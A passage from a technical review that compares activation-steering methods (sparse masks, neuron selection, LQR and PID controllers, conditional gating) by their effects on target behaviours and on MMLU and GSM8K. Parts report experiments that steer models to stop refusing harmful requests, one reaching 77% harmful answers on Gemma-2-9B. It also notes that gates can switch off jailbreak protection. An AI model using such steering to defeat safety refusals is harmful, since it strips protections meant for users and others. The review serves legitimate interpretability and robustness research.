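CAS-BiPO builds on BiPO, which learns a dense vector from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Adding the vector makes the preferred answers more likely, and subtracting it makes them less likely. CAS-BiPO learns the mask and the vector together, with a penalty that is supposed to push the mask towards a chosen share of zeros. The tests used Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, both trained as chat assistants.

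Their headline result is that 10% to 30% of the coordinates keep 97% to 100% of the dense vector's effect. Both figures are too favourable. When they set targets of 70%, 80% and 90% zeros for the power-seeking masks, they got 66%, 68% and 68%. For hallucination and jailbreak resistance, the share of zeros was 55% to 57%. The masks therefore kept roughly 30% to 45% of the coordinates, and 35% of the dense power-seeking vector's entries were already close to zero. The penalty's sign flips at random with the direction of steering, so the penalty cancels out on average, which may explain why the targets made so little difference.

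The effect figures are ratios of scores on a scale from 1 to 4. For power-seeking, the dense vector scored 2.94 and the masked vectors 2.86 or 2.87, which gives the 97%. But the unsteered model presumably scored about 2, since the dense vector scored 1.79 at α = −1 and 2.16 at α = 1. Measured from that baseline, the masked vectors kept about 92% of the effect. For wealth-seeking, the scores were 3.96 and 3.98, so close to the top of the scale that a real difference in strength might not show.

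The same α can also produce pushes of different strength, because the two methods learn different vectors. At α = 1, jailbreaks succeeded 82% of the time with the dense vector and 49% with the masked ones. At α = 2, the rates were 0% and about 2%.

Doan and colleagues also tried to show that the mask finds the coordinates that matter. After steering layer 15, they measured how much each coordinate changed at layer 16. One mask covered 26.7% of the coordinates and, by their account, 94.3% of the change, compared with 51.2% for a random set of the same size. The 94.3% is hard to reconcile with the averages they report, 0.038 per coordinate inside the mask and 0.017 over all coordinates, which would put the mask's share at about 58%. Even if the 94.3% is right, the residual stream carries whatever they add at layer 15 straight into layer 16, so the coordinates they steered were bound to change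 the most.

Their results support the claim that a good part of the vector is unnecessary. They also argue that the mask spares the model's general abilities, but they did not test any of those abilities.

### A hundred coordinates or fewer

Two other methods use far fewer coordinates. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, start from the fact that a weight matrix W multiplies each entry of its input x by one of its columns and adds up the results:

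Wx = Σ xᵢwᵢ

Changing a single entry xᵢ adds a multiple of the column wᵢ, just as a single actuator acts through one column of B. If xᵢ belongs to the output of an attention head, wᵢ generally has a nonzero entry for every coordinate of the residual stream, so a sparse change to the head's output becomes a dense change to the residual stream.

The AUSteer method compares right and wrong answers to the same questions. For each coordinate, it computes r, the share of pairs in which the value is higher for the right answer, or lower if that is more common. It selects up to 100 coordinates with the highest r and multiplies each by 1 + αr if it is usually higher for right answers, and by 1 − αr if it is usually lower. The best values of α were between 8 and 100, so the changes can be large even though they affect few coordinates. A coordinate with r = 0.9 that is usually higher for right answers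 would become 8 to 91 times as large.

On Gemma-2-9B-it, they averaged accuracy over three tests of common sense and two of school mathematics:

| Intervention | Coordinates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 78.2% |
| AUSteer with random coordinates | at most 100 | 79.1% |
| Difference-of-means vector | 3,584 | 81.1% |
| AUSteer with a constant shift instead of scaling | at most 100 | 82.1% |
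| AUSteer | at most 100 | 84.0% |

The choice of coordinates matters, since random ones achieved little. But when Feng and colleagues replaced AUSteer's scaling with a constant shift, which is what a trimmed steering vector would apply, only about a third of its lead over the dense vector remained. Most of the lead therefore seems to come from adapting the change to each input. The remaining third may not be due to sparsity either, because AUSteer and the dense vector act on different parts of the network.

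Adding more coordinates made AUSteer worse. On COPA, a test in which the model picks the likelier cause or effect of an event, Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 70.8% unsteered and 82.8% with fewer than 100 coordinates. The score fell to 77.2% with 200 coordinates, 73.2% with 500, and 70.4% with 10,000. Feng and colleagues conclude that the extra coordinates carry harmful signals. That fits the decline from the peak, but even with 10,000 coordinates the model scored only 0.4 points lower than it did unsteered, a difference of two questions out of 500. Steering many coordinates might also have worked better with a much smaller push on each extra one.

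Feng and colleagues steered the model to do better on each test and then scored it on that same test, so all of these accuracy figures measure the intended effect. They don't measure, for example, how steering for common sense affects mathematics. Feng and colleagues also report that different tasks use almost entirely different coordinates. That would be encouraging if each coordinate affected only the task for which AUSteer selected it, but they did not test whether it does.

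In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) choose coordinates in a way that resembles choosing the best k actuators from a list. They call each coordinate of an attention head's output a neuron, and the three models they used have between 70,000 and 147,000 neurons. They first estimate each neuron's effect from its gradient and from how much its activation changes when the prompt contains worked examples. They then start with the n neurons with the largest estimates and jointly adjust which neurons to push and how strongly, to make the right answer as likely as possible with at most n neurons.

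The experiment used 12 small tasks, such as naming a country's capital or picking out the fruit from a list of words. The models were given only the question, with no instructions or examples, and usually failed without steering. The table gives the range of average accuracies over three models and two groups of tasks.

| How they chose the neurons | 64 neurons | 2,560 to 4,096 neurons |
|---|---|---|
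| By separate estimates, with one common strength | 53–74% | 80–88% |
| Adjusted together | 86–98% | 89–99% |

A dense vector built from the average outputs of selected attention heads reached only 33% to 63%, even at its best layer. The comparison within the table is more informative because only the number of neurons changes. When Ernst and colleagues chose neurons by their separate estimates, thousands worked much better than 64, but 64 were almost enough once they adjusted the set as a whole. Similarly, in control, Zare and colleagues found that an actuator's importance in the dense controller was a poor guide to whether to keep it.

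This is strong evidence for the first claim, at least for tasks with one-word answers. Weak steering doesn't explain the result either. Ernst and colleagues summed the absolute sizes of all the pushes and found no general tendency for one method to push harder than another.

Trimming involved more of a trade-off on the AXBENCH concepts, where the model has to write whole answers. About 1,000 neurons did as well as the full set, and smaller sets scored lower, although 64 neurons still matched some dense methods. The AXBENCH score includes relevance and fluency, so it should have risen if the removed neurons had mainly been doing damage. It does not cover knowledge or arithmetic, which trimming may affect differently.

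Many of the chosen neurons were also not specific to one concept. For 150 concepts that Gemma-2-9B could express well with 256 neurons each, 81 neurons appeared in more than 80% of the sets. At least a quarter of a typical set was therefore common to most concepts, even unrelated ones, though related concepts shared more neurons. So even a small set of neurons can include many that the model uses for almost everything it writes.

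### What a weaker dense vector would show

Even a vector of random numbers keeps much of its effect when trimmed to a small share of its coordinates, so this result is not by itself evidence of a special sparse structure. Suppose the entries of v follow a bell curve, the intended effect is proportional to how far the push moves the activations along v, and side effects are spread evenly, so that damage is proportional to the squared length of the push. The largest 30% of the entries contain 78% of the squared length of v, so steering with only these entries gives 78% of the effect and 78% of the damage.

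| Entries kept | Effect | Damage | Damage from the full vector, turned down to the same effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest 50% | 93% | 93% | 86% |
| Largest 30% | 78% | 78% | 61% |
| Largest 10% | 44% | 44% | 19% |
| Random 30% | 30% | 30% | 9% |

Trimming reduces the damage in every row, but scaling down the full vector reduces it more. An experimenter who compared only the full and trimmed vectors could easily credit sparsity for the reduction. This mistake is even easier to make if the behaviour is already near its maximum, because the steering effect lost by trimming then barely lowers the scores.

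Trimming a dense vector works better than scaling it down if the removed entries do damage without contributing to the effect. Suppose half of the squared length of v lies in entries that have nothing to do with the target behaviour. Removing them halves the damage and leaves the effect unchanged, whereas scaling down the full vector to halve the damage reduces the effect by almost 30%. Trimming can also increase the damage if the removed entries were cancelling the side effects of others, as the second actuator did in the plan that protected a quantity.

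A direct test would be to steer with only the removed part. If the second claim is true, this should lower scores on tests such as MMLU but barely change the target behaviour. If it changes neither, the removed part was inert.

The first claim can be tested with random masks. If keeping a random 30% of the entries works as well as keeping the chosen 30%, it doesn't matter which entries are kept. Feng and colleagues ran this test on the target tasks, and the chosen entries worked better than random ones. Doan and colleagues compared their chosen entries with a random set only on how much the activations changed. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, removed a random 40% of a refusal vector's entries and kept most of its effect. Removing random entries reduces the vector's strength, so this result suggests that the full vector was stronger than necessary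 and that a weaker dense vector might have worked as well.

None of these studies appears to report MMLU or GSM8K scores for a random mask, or for a dense vector weakened to match the sparse one. Rodríguez and colleagues came closest to this comparison when they varied the length of training. After 100 steps instead of 1,000, LinEAS had only a mild effect on toxicity, and after 10,000 the model's abilities gradually declined. They can also weaken a trained map simply by mixing the steered activations with the original ones. They used this method to control the style of an image generator, and using it for toxicity would have provided the missing comparison.

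The largest reported benefit for general ability comes from *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues, 2026). Its sparse refusal intervention was no more damaging than the dense one in ten of twelve comparisons. On Phi-4-Mini, the sparse version lowered the MMLU score by 2 points and the dense version by 22, while the drops on GSM8K were 1 and 28 points. The dense version did little damage to the other three models, lowering their MMLU scores by 0.7 to 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 to 1.0 for the sparse version. One of the three, Gemma-2-2B, lost more on GSM8K with the sparse version (3.0 points against 1.6).

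The dense version in this comparison also acted on every component before a chosen layer, which is much broader than adding one vector at one layer. The sparse version left out both components and coordinates, so the result doesn't show which omission helped. The sparse version also had about 7% less effect on Phi-4-Mini. That could help explain the 20-point difference, because a small change in effect can matter a great deal when a model is close to breaking, as it did with O'Brien and colleagues' refusal feature in the related Phi-3 Mini.

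## Do methods that limit the effect protect abilities better than methods that limit the input?

Sparse steering limits how many features or coordinates an experimenter can push on. An experimenter can instead push on all of them and penalise or forbid unwanted effects, as in the plan that used a second actuator to protect a quantity. The best-matched comparison favours limiting the effects, but that comparison measured next-word probabilities rather than abilities. In tests of ability, the clearest gains came from methods that hardly act on ordinary prompts.

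### Steering as optimal control

The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) is a standard way to minimise a quadratic cost in which Q weights the state and R weights the input. Skifstad and colleagues adapted it to language models in April 2026. Their method, Activation-LQR (A-LQR), treats layers as time steps.

They start from examples with and without the wanted behaviour, such as harmless and toxic text, and subtract the average activations at each layer k. The difference has a length μ_k and a direction v_k. The controller aims for activations that satisfy

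v_kᵀh_k = λμ_k

where the user sets λ, so the target is a single number per layer. They then linearise each layer around the average activations of the wanted examples. This gives a matrix of derivatives A_k for each layer, and B is the identity matrix. LQR works backwards from the last layer to find the gains K_k that minimise

Σ (δh_kᵀQ_kδh_k + u_kᵀR_ku_k)

where δh_k is the gap between the current activations and the nearest ones that meet the target. When the model runs, the controller measures h_k and adds

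u_k = (λμ_k − v_kᵀh_k) K_kv_k

The vector K_kv_k does not depend on the text, so A-LQR adds a fixed dense direction at each layer, much as ordinary steering does. Only the coefficient changes, and it is large when the behaviour is far below its target and zero when the activations already meet the target.

Working backwards helps because later layers amplify some pushes and weaken others. Suppose a second layer doubles any change it receives from the first, and the operator wants a total change of 1. Adding 1 at each layer produces a change of 3. Adding 1 only after the second layer reaches the target with an energy of 1. The plan that uses the least energy adds 0.4 at the first layer and 0.2 at the second, for an energy of 0.2.

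In principle, Q could heavily penalize movements that hurt arithmetic, for example. Skifstad and colleagues instead tuned Q and R by experiment, choosing settings based on their effect on the target behaviour and the variety of the text. So A-LQR protects other abilities mainly by keeping the push small, which is partly a limit on the input.

A controller computed in advance also works only if A_k stays roughly the same from one text to the next. A test on Gemma-2-2B sampled 50 of these derivative matrices at each layer and scored, from 0 to 1, how similar the directions were in which they act most strongly. For arbitrary prompts, the similarity reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was lower in the middle. For prompts about a single topic, it was around 0.5 in the middle layers. The plan is therefore only a rough guide in the middle layers, and the feedback has to make up for its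 errors. In ten steered runs, the error stayed within a theoretical limit, but the constants in that limit were estimated from runs of the same kind, so this doesn't guarantee the same for new text.

The main test was toxicity. Each cell shows the share of toxic continuations and then MMLU accuracy.

| | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 4.2% / 54.5% | 5.1% / 66.0% | 3.3% / 79.4% |
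| Plain dense vector (ActAdd) | 1.1% / 35.8% | 0.6% / 47.8% | 0.2% / 61.2% |
| Mean-AcT, another dense method | 0.5% / 54.6% | 0.7% / 66.1% | 3.6% / 78.5% |
| A-LQR | 0.2% / 53.6% | 0.1% / 67.1% | 0.1% / 78.5% |

On Qwen, the plain vector and A-LQR reduced toxicity almost equally, but the plain vector lowered MMLU accuracy by 18 points and A-LQR lowered it by one. Mean-AcT also preserved MMLU accuracy on the two smaller models, though it reduced toxicity somewhat less. A simpler dense method can therefore protect abilities nearly as well by this measure. A-LQR made Gemma's text less natural, raising its perplexity by 37%.

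MMLU may also be a lenient test for A-LQR, which pushes only at the last token. It was lenient for Zhang and colleagues' features when those acted only at the last token. If the model had to write out a solution, A-LQR would push at each new token.

The losses were larger when Skifstad and colleagues steered for truthfulness. On Qwen-2.5-32B, A-LQR raised the combined score for truthful and informative answers from 55% to 85%, but MMLU accuracy fell from 83% to 75%. On the 14B model, A-LQR raised the score from 53% to 76% and lowered MMLU by seven points, while ODESteer, a rival dense method, reached 72% and lowered MMLU by less than one point.

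Meeting the numerical target did not always produce the intended behaviour. One experiment used A-LQR to stop Gemma-2-9B from refusing harmful requests. The refusals disappeared, but the model gave a harmful answer to only 14% of the requests and failed to address the others. Steering at every token raised the share of harmful answers to 77%. A direction that separates refusal from non-refusal evidently does not capture everything involved in compliance.

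### Correcting errors that persist

A thermostat that heats in proportion to the temperature gap never quite closes the gap. Suppose a room keeps 80% of its warmth each hour, and the operator wants it one degree above the outdoor temperature. If the heater supplies half a unit of heat an hour per degree of shortfall, the room settles at 0.71 degrees above the outdoor temperature. Holding it at one degree takes 0.2 units an hour, but the heater supplies nothing when there is no shortfall.

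*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (October 2025) applies this argument to steering. A difference-of-means vector r(k) is the average gap at layer k between the activations that the experimenter wants and those the model produces. Adding a multiple of it is proportional control, so a steady disturbance, such as variation between prompts that the average misses, leaves part of the gap open. The paper's remedy is the controller found in most industrial equipment, known as PID for its proportional, integral and derivative terms:

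u(k) = K_p r(k) + K_i Σ r(j) + K_d (r(k) − r(k−1))

where the sum runs over the earlier layers. The integral term adds up past gaps, so it can keep pushing after the current gap has closed. This can carry the activations past the target, and the derivative term damps the overshoot by responding to how fast the gap is changing. In a test on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, proportional control left a lasting error, adding the integral term removed it but overshot badly, and adding the derivative term reduced the overshoot.

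PID steering uses feedback while the experimenter computes the vectors. As Skifstad and colleagues point out, the model then receives the same precomputed vectors whatever it is writing, so the method is effectively open-loop in use. Its formula has no term for side effects, so any benefit to other abilities has to come from reaching the target more efficiently.

That benefit looks small. On Llama-3-8B, PID steering reduced toxic continuations from 5.8% to 0.7% and proportional control reduced them to 1.2%, but the ranges of variation between runs overlapped. MMLU accuracy was nearly the same with both (64.5% and 64.2%, against 65.3% unsteered). In tests of steering to remove refusals, PID lowered scores on a short version of GSM8K less than a difference-of-means vector did with Qwen2.5-14B (1.2 points against 3.1), but more with Gemma-2-9B (4.0 against 3.1). Skifstad and colleagues also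 tried the method on Qwen-2.5-14B, and toxicity rose slightly, from 3.3% to 3.5%.

### Choosing a direction by its effects

A fixed vector can also have fewer side effects if the experimenter chooses its direction by what it does to the output. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, developed an early method of this kind, SAE-TS, which uses an SAE to measure effects instead of to steer. They steered Gemma-2-2B with each of 50,000 vectors, let it write, and ran the text back through the model to see how the average activations of 16,384 features changed. They then fitted a linear formula that predicts the changes y from the steering vector x:

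y ≈ xM + b

To raise feature j, they steer along

s = M_j/‖M_j‖ − Mb/‖Mb‖

where M_j is column j of M. The first term is the direction that raises feature j the most. Since b holds the changes that the formula predicts for any vector, the second term pushes against side effects that steering vectors have in common. It does not hold each of the other 16,383 features still, so the protection is looser than "minimising side effects" suggests.

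The measurements show why a feature's own decoder direction can be a poor choice for steering. One feature was active on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January". Steering with its decoder direction made the model write the digits of years, and the feature whose activation rose most had no clear meaning and was active on 45% of tokens.

Chalnev and colleagues compared SAE-TS with a dense vector and a single SAE feature on nine topics. They had another model score how well the text covered the topic and how coherent it was, then multiplied the two scores. At the best strength for each method, SAE-TS averaged 0.36, the dense vector 0.22 and the single feature 0.13. SAE-TS did best on seven topics. The single feature beat the dense vector on only two, weddings and praise. As in AXBENCH, the combined score mixes effect with damage, and coherence over 32 tokens doesn't measure knowledge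 or arithmetic. Still, the SAE worked better in this comparison as a tool for measuring the effects of steering than as a source of features to steer with.

Another option is to cap the change in the model's output. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero if they are identical. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025), in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, require that

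KL(p ‖ p′) ≤ ε

where p and p′ are the next-token probabilities before and after steering, and ε is 0.001. This is a tight limit. If two words are equally likely, it allows steering to change the odds to about 52 to 48. When the output responds almost linearly, their formula for the largest permitted strength reduces to 2√ε/a, where a is the length of the change in the model's output scores per unit of steering. A further term lowers the limit if the response is curved.

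Small shifts can add up: a divergence of 0.001 per token comes to 1 over 1,000 tokens. Azizi and colleagues also set *a* to the median over 50 sampled activations, so the limit may not hold where the model is more sensitive than the median.

Their dense vector, which makes models reason more briefly, shortened an 8B model's reasoning on GSM8K by 67% with no loss of accuracy. It shortened QwQ-32B's reasoning by 46% on GSM8K and by 51% on MATH500, a harder set of problems. A dense vector can therefore change how a model reasons a great deal without hurting its mathematics. The results are weaker evidence about the limit itself, because the baselines were other ways of shortening the reasoning rather than the same vector with a looser limit. A cap on total change also restricts the wanted effect as much as the unwanted ones, so it is a way of steering weakly, with the strength measured at the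 output.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, use KL divergence to choose the direction as well. For a small push δh at an intermediate layer,

KL ≈ ½ δhᵀGδh, with G = JᵀHJ

J contains the derivatives of the last layer's activations with respect to the steered ones. H, the Fisher information, describes how sensitive the next-token probabilities are to changes at the last layer. This has the same form as the damage formula of Nguyen and colleagues, with G in place of Σ. If q describes how the target concept responds to each coordinate, the cheapest push with qᵀδh = ρ is

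δh = ρ G†q / (qᵀG†q)

where G† is the pseudo-inverse of G. Ordinary steering treats every direction as equally costly, which amounts to replacing G with the identity matrix.

Suppose pushing along either of two directions changes a concept equally, but pushes along the second disturb the output 100 times as much. A method that ignores this difference pushes by 0.5 along each to change the concept by 1, and does 12.6 units of damage. The least damaging push that makes the same change is 0.99 along the first and 0.01 along the second, which does 0.495 units. This push is about 40% longer but does 25 times less damage.

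Real models are also more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others. In GPT-2 Small, the directions that matter for the next token effectively span 2% to 17% of the dimensions, depending on the layer. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, they span about eight or fewer of the 4,096 dimensions at the early and middle layers, although this estimate comes from a 50-dimensional approximation.

Wang and colleagues then compared the methods at equal effect. They steered the models towards three verb forms, such as "runs" instead of "run", and adjusted every method until the probability of the target form reached 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. At each level, they measured how much the relative probabilities of all unrelated words had shifted. The table shows the median ratio, over cases, of each rival method's shift to the shift from Wang and colleagues' method.

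| | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-of-means vector | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| Same procedure with G replaced by the identity | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |
| Best of five rival methods in each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |

The second row is the most informative, because it compares methods that differ only in how they measure side effects. It shows that a dense push disturbs unrelated words less when the experimenter takes side effects into account. But the difference-of-means vector still did better in about 30% of cases. The advantage over the identity matrix was also no longer significant at the deepest layers tested in the two larger models.

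Verb forms are also much simpler than refusal. G covers only the next token, but attention can carry the steered activations to later tokens, so a direction that has almost no effect on the next token may still change the answer later. Wang and colleagues report no MMLU or GSM8K scores, and their method needs a few hundred partial runs of the model for every case.

### Steering only some prompts

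For refusal, an experimenter can often avoid the trade-off by leaving harmless prompts alone. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, replace the fixed vector with a matrix Δ that computes the push from the activations:

h′ = h + λΔh

They collect the activations of harmless prompts as the columns of a matrix H_b and require

ΔH_b = 0

so that the push vanishes on those prompts. Among the matrices that satisfy this, they look for one that turns the activations of harmful prompts into a refusal vector r, with a penalty on large entries. The constraint cannot hold exactly if the harmless activations span every dimension, since Δ would then have to be zero. They therefore ignore the directions along which those activations are smallest, and the push on harmless prompts is small rather than absent.

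The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, in that order, all instruction-tuned. The harmless requests are ones that sound dangerous.

| | Jailbreaks resisted | Harmless requests answered | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 48 / 21 / 25% | 92 / 97 / 82% | 81 / 96 / 79% |
| Plain refusal vector | 100 / 100 / 99% | 4 / 72 / 6% | 65 / 1 / 0% |
| CAST, a conditional method | 81 / 67 / 73% | 90 / 94 / 76% | 0 / 0 / 0% |
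| AlphaSteer | 92 / 97 / 98% | 91 / 96 / 79% | 84 / 95 / 79% |

AlphaSteer resisted almost as many jailbreaks as the plain vector, with almost no loss on GSM8K. Sheng and colleagues also varied the steering strength. As the other methods resisted more jailbreaks, their scores fell, while AlphaSteer's held steady, so one badly chosen setting doesn't fully explain the plain vector's losses.

AlphaSteer adds almost nothing on the benchmark prompts, so these results don't show that it does less damage than plain steering when it acts. On harmful prompts, it adds roughly the same refusal vector as plain steering. This hardly matters for a behaviour like refusal, which the model needs only on certain prompts. But the approach offers little help with behaviours that should change on every prompt, such as sycophancy or truthfulness.

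CAST adds the refusal vector only if the activations are similar enough to those of known harmful prompts. This is sparsity in time, like the gate that Ding and colleagues added to their SAE method, and it works only if the condition separates harmful prompts from harmless ones well. Sheng and colleagues report that CAST scored zero on GSM8K because it classified the mathematics problems as harmful requests. They were testing a rival to their own method, and a better threshold might have avoided the problem, but the result shows that a gate can fail completely on a kind of prompt that its designer did not consider.

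A gate can also close gradually. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) measures how far a prompt is from the nearest unwanted example and ranks this distance against reference distances, giving a value r between 0 and 1. The gate leaves the steering strength unchanged up to a chosen rank p, and above that multiplies it by

g = (1 − r)/(1 − p)

so steering stops for prompts unlike anything in the examples. This would suit the mathematics problems that CAST mistook for attacks. It could also switch off protection against an unfamiliar jailbreak.

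If steering lowers accuracy by 30 points and a gate turns it on for 3% of harmless prompts, average accuracy on harmless prompts falls by only 0.9 points, but accuracy on that 3% still falls by 30 points.

### What the constraints miss

A constraint protects only what its designer measured, as the GSM8K losses of Raj's dense vectors showed. AlphaSteer protects prompts that resemble its harmless sample, SAE-TS corrects for changes that an SAE can detect, and the Fisher matrix covers only the next token.

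Linear predictions also become less reliable as steering gets stronger. Wang and colleagues therefore take several small steps and recompute the direction as they go, although on the larger models they keep J fixed to save time. SAE-TS doesn't correct for this, and at very high strengths its vector for "London" made the model write only about fashion shows and art exhibitions in London.

Dense controllers are also harder to inspect. A person can describe a feature intervention by naming a feature and a value, though the feature's label may be wrong. AlphaSteer's Δ has about 17 million entries per steered layer for a model with 4,096 coordinates. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) criticizes AlphaSteer for being hard to inspect and proposes a single gate value per token, which shows which tokens triggered the steering. The change made to the activations can still be dense. In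 the paper's tests on three models, this method achieved a better trade-off between the intended effect and MMLU accuracy than AlphaSteer did. AlphaSteer did particularly badly on Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the models on which Sheng and colleagues had reported almost no loss. The two papers used different tests and settings, so AlphaSteer's protection may depend on the task.

### Selecting features by their effects

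A method can limit effects and also use few actuators. An engineer could apply the Gramian methods for actuator selection to a language model by replacing the identity matrix in A-LQR with the SAE's decoder directions and choosing a few columns. None of the steering methods described here does this. A-LQR and PID steering push on every coordinate. In *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*, Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (2026) reduce LQR to a small subspace built from contrasting examples and push only when the feature is off target. But they do this to save computation, and their models control robots. They also cite earlier work that defines the controllability of features in other robot models.

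The Fisher method comes close to supplying the missing observability Gramian, which measures how strongly a change in the state affects the system's output. Control engineers pair this matrix with the controllability Gramian. For a linear system whose output appears only at the last layer, the observability Gramian has the form JᵀHJ, the same as G.

This suggests a simple way to rank latent features. To change the concept by ρ using only the decoder direction d, an experimenter has to push by ρ/(qᵀd), and the predicted disturbance is

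½ρ² · dᵀGd / (qᵀd)²

In the two-direction example, changing one feature along the first direction causes collateral damage of 0.5, almost as little as the best dense push (0.495). Changing one feature along the second direction has the same effect on the concept but causes damage of 50, four times that of the dense push that ignores how damaging each direction is (12.6).

Current methods for choosing SAE features mostly use other information. The four rules that Liu and colleagues compared rank each feature by the difference in its average activation between contrasting examples, the difference in its firing frequency, both differences together, or how much its activation reveals about the model's behaviour. These scores help find features related to the target, but they don't estimate what else a push would disturb. A ranking based on G would add that estimate, though only for small pushes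 and the next token. To protect arithmetic or refusal, the experimenter would still need a matrix that measures changes in those behaviours.
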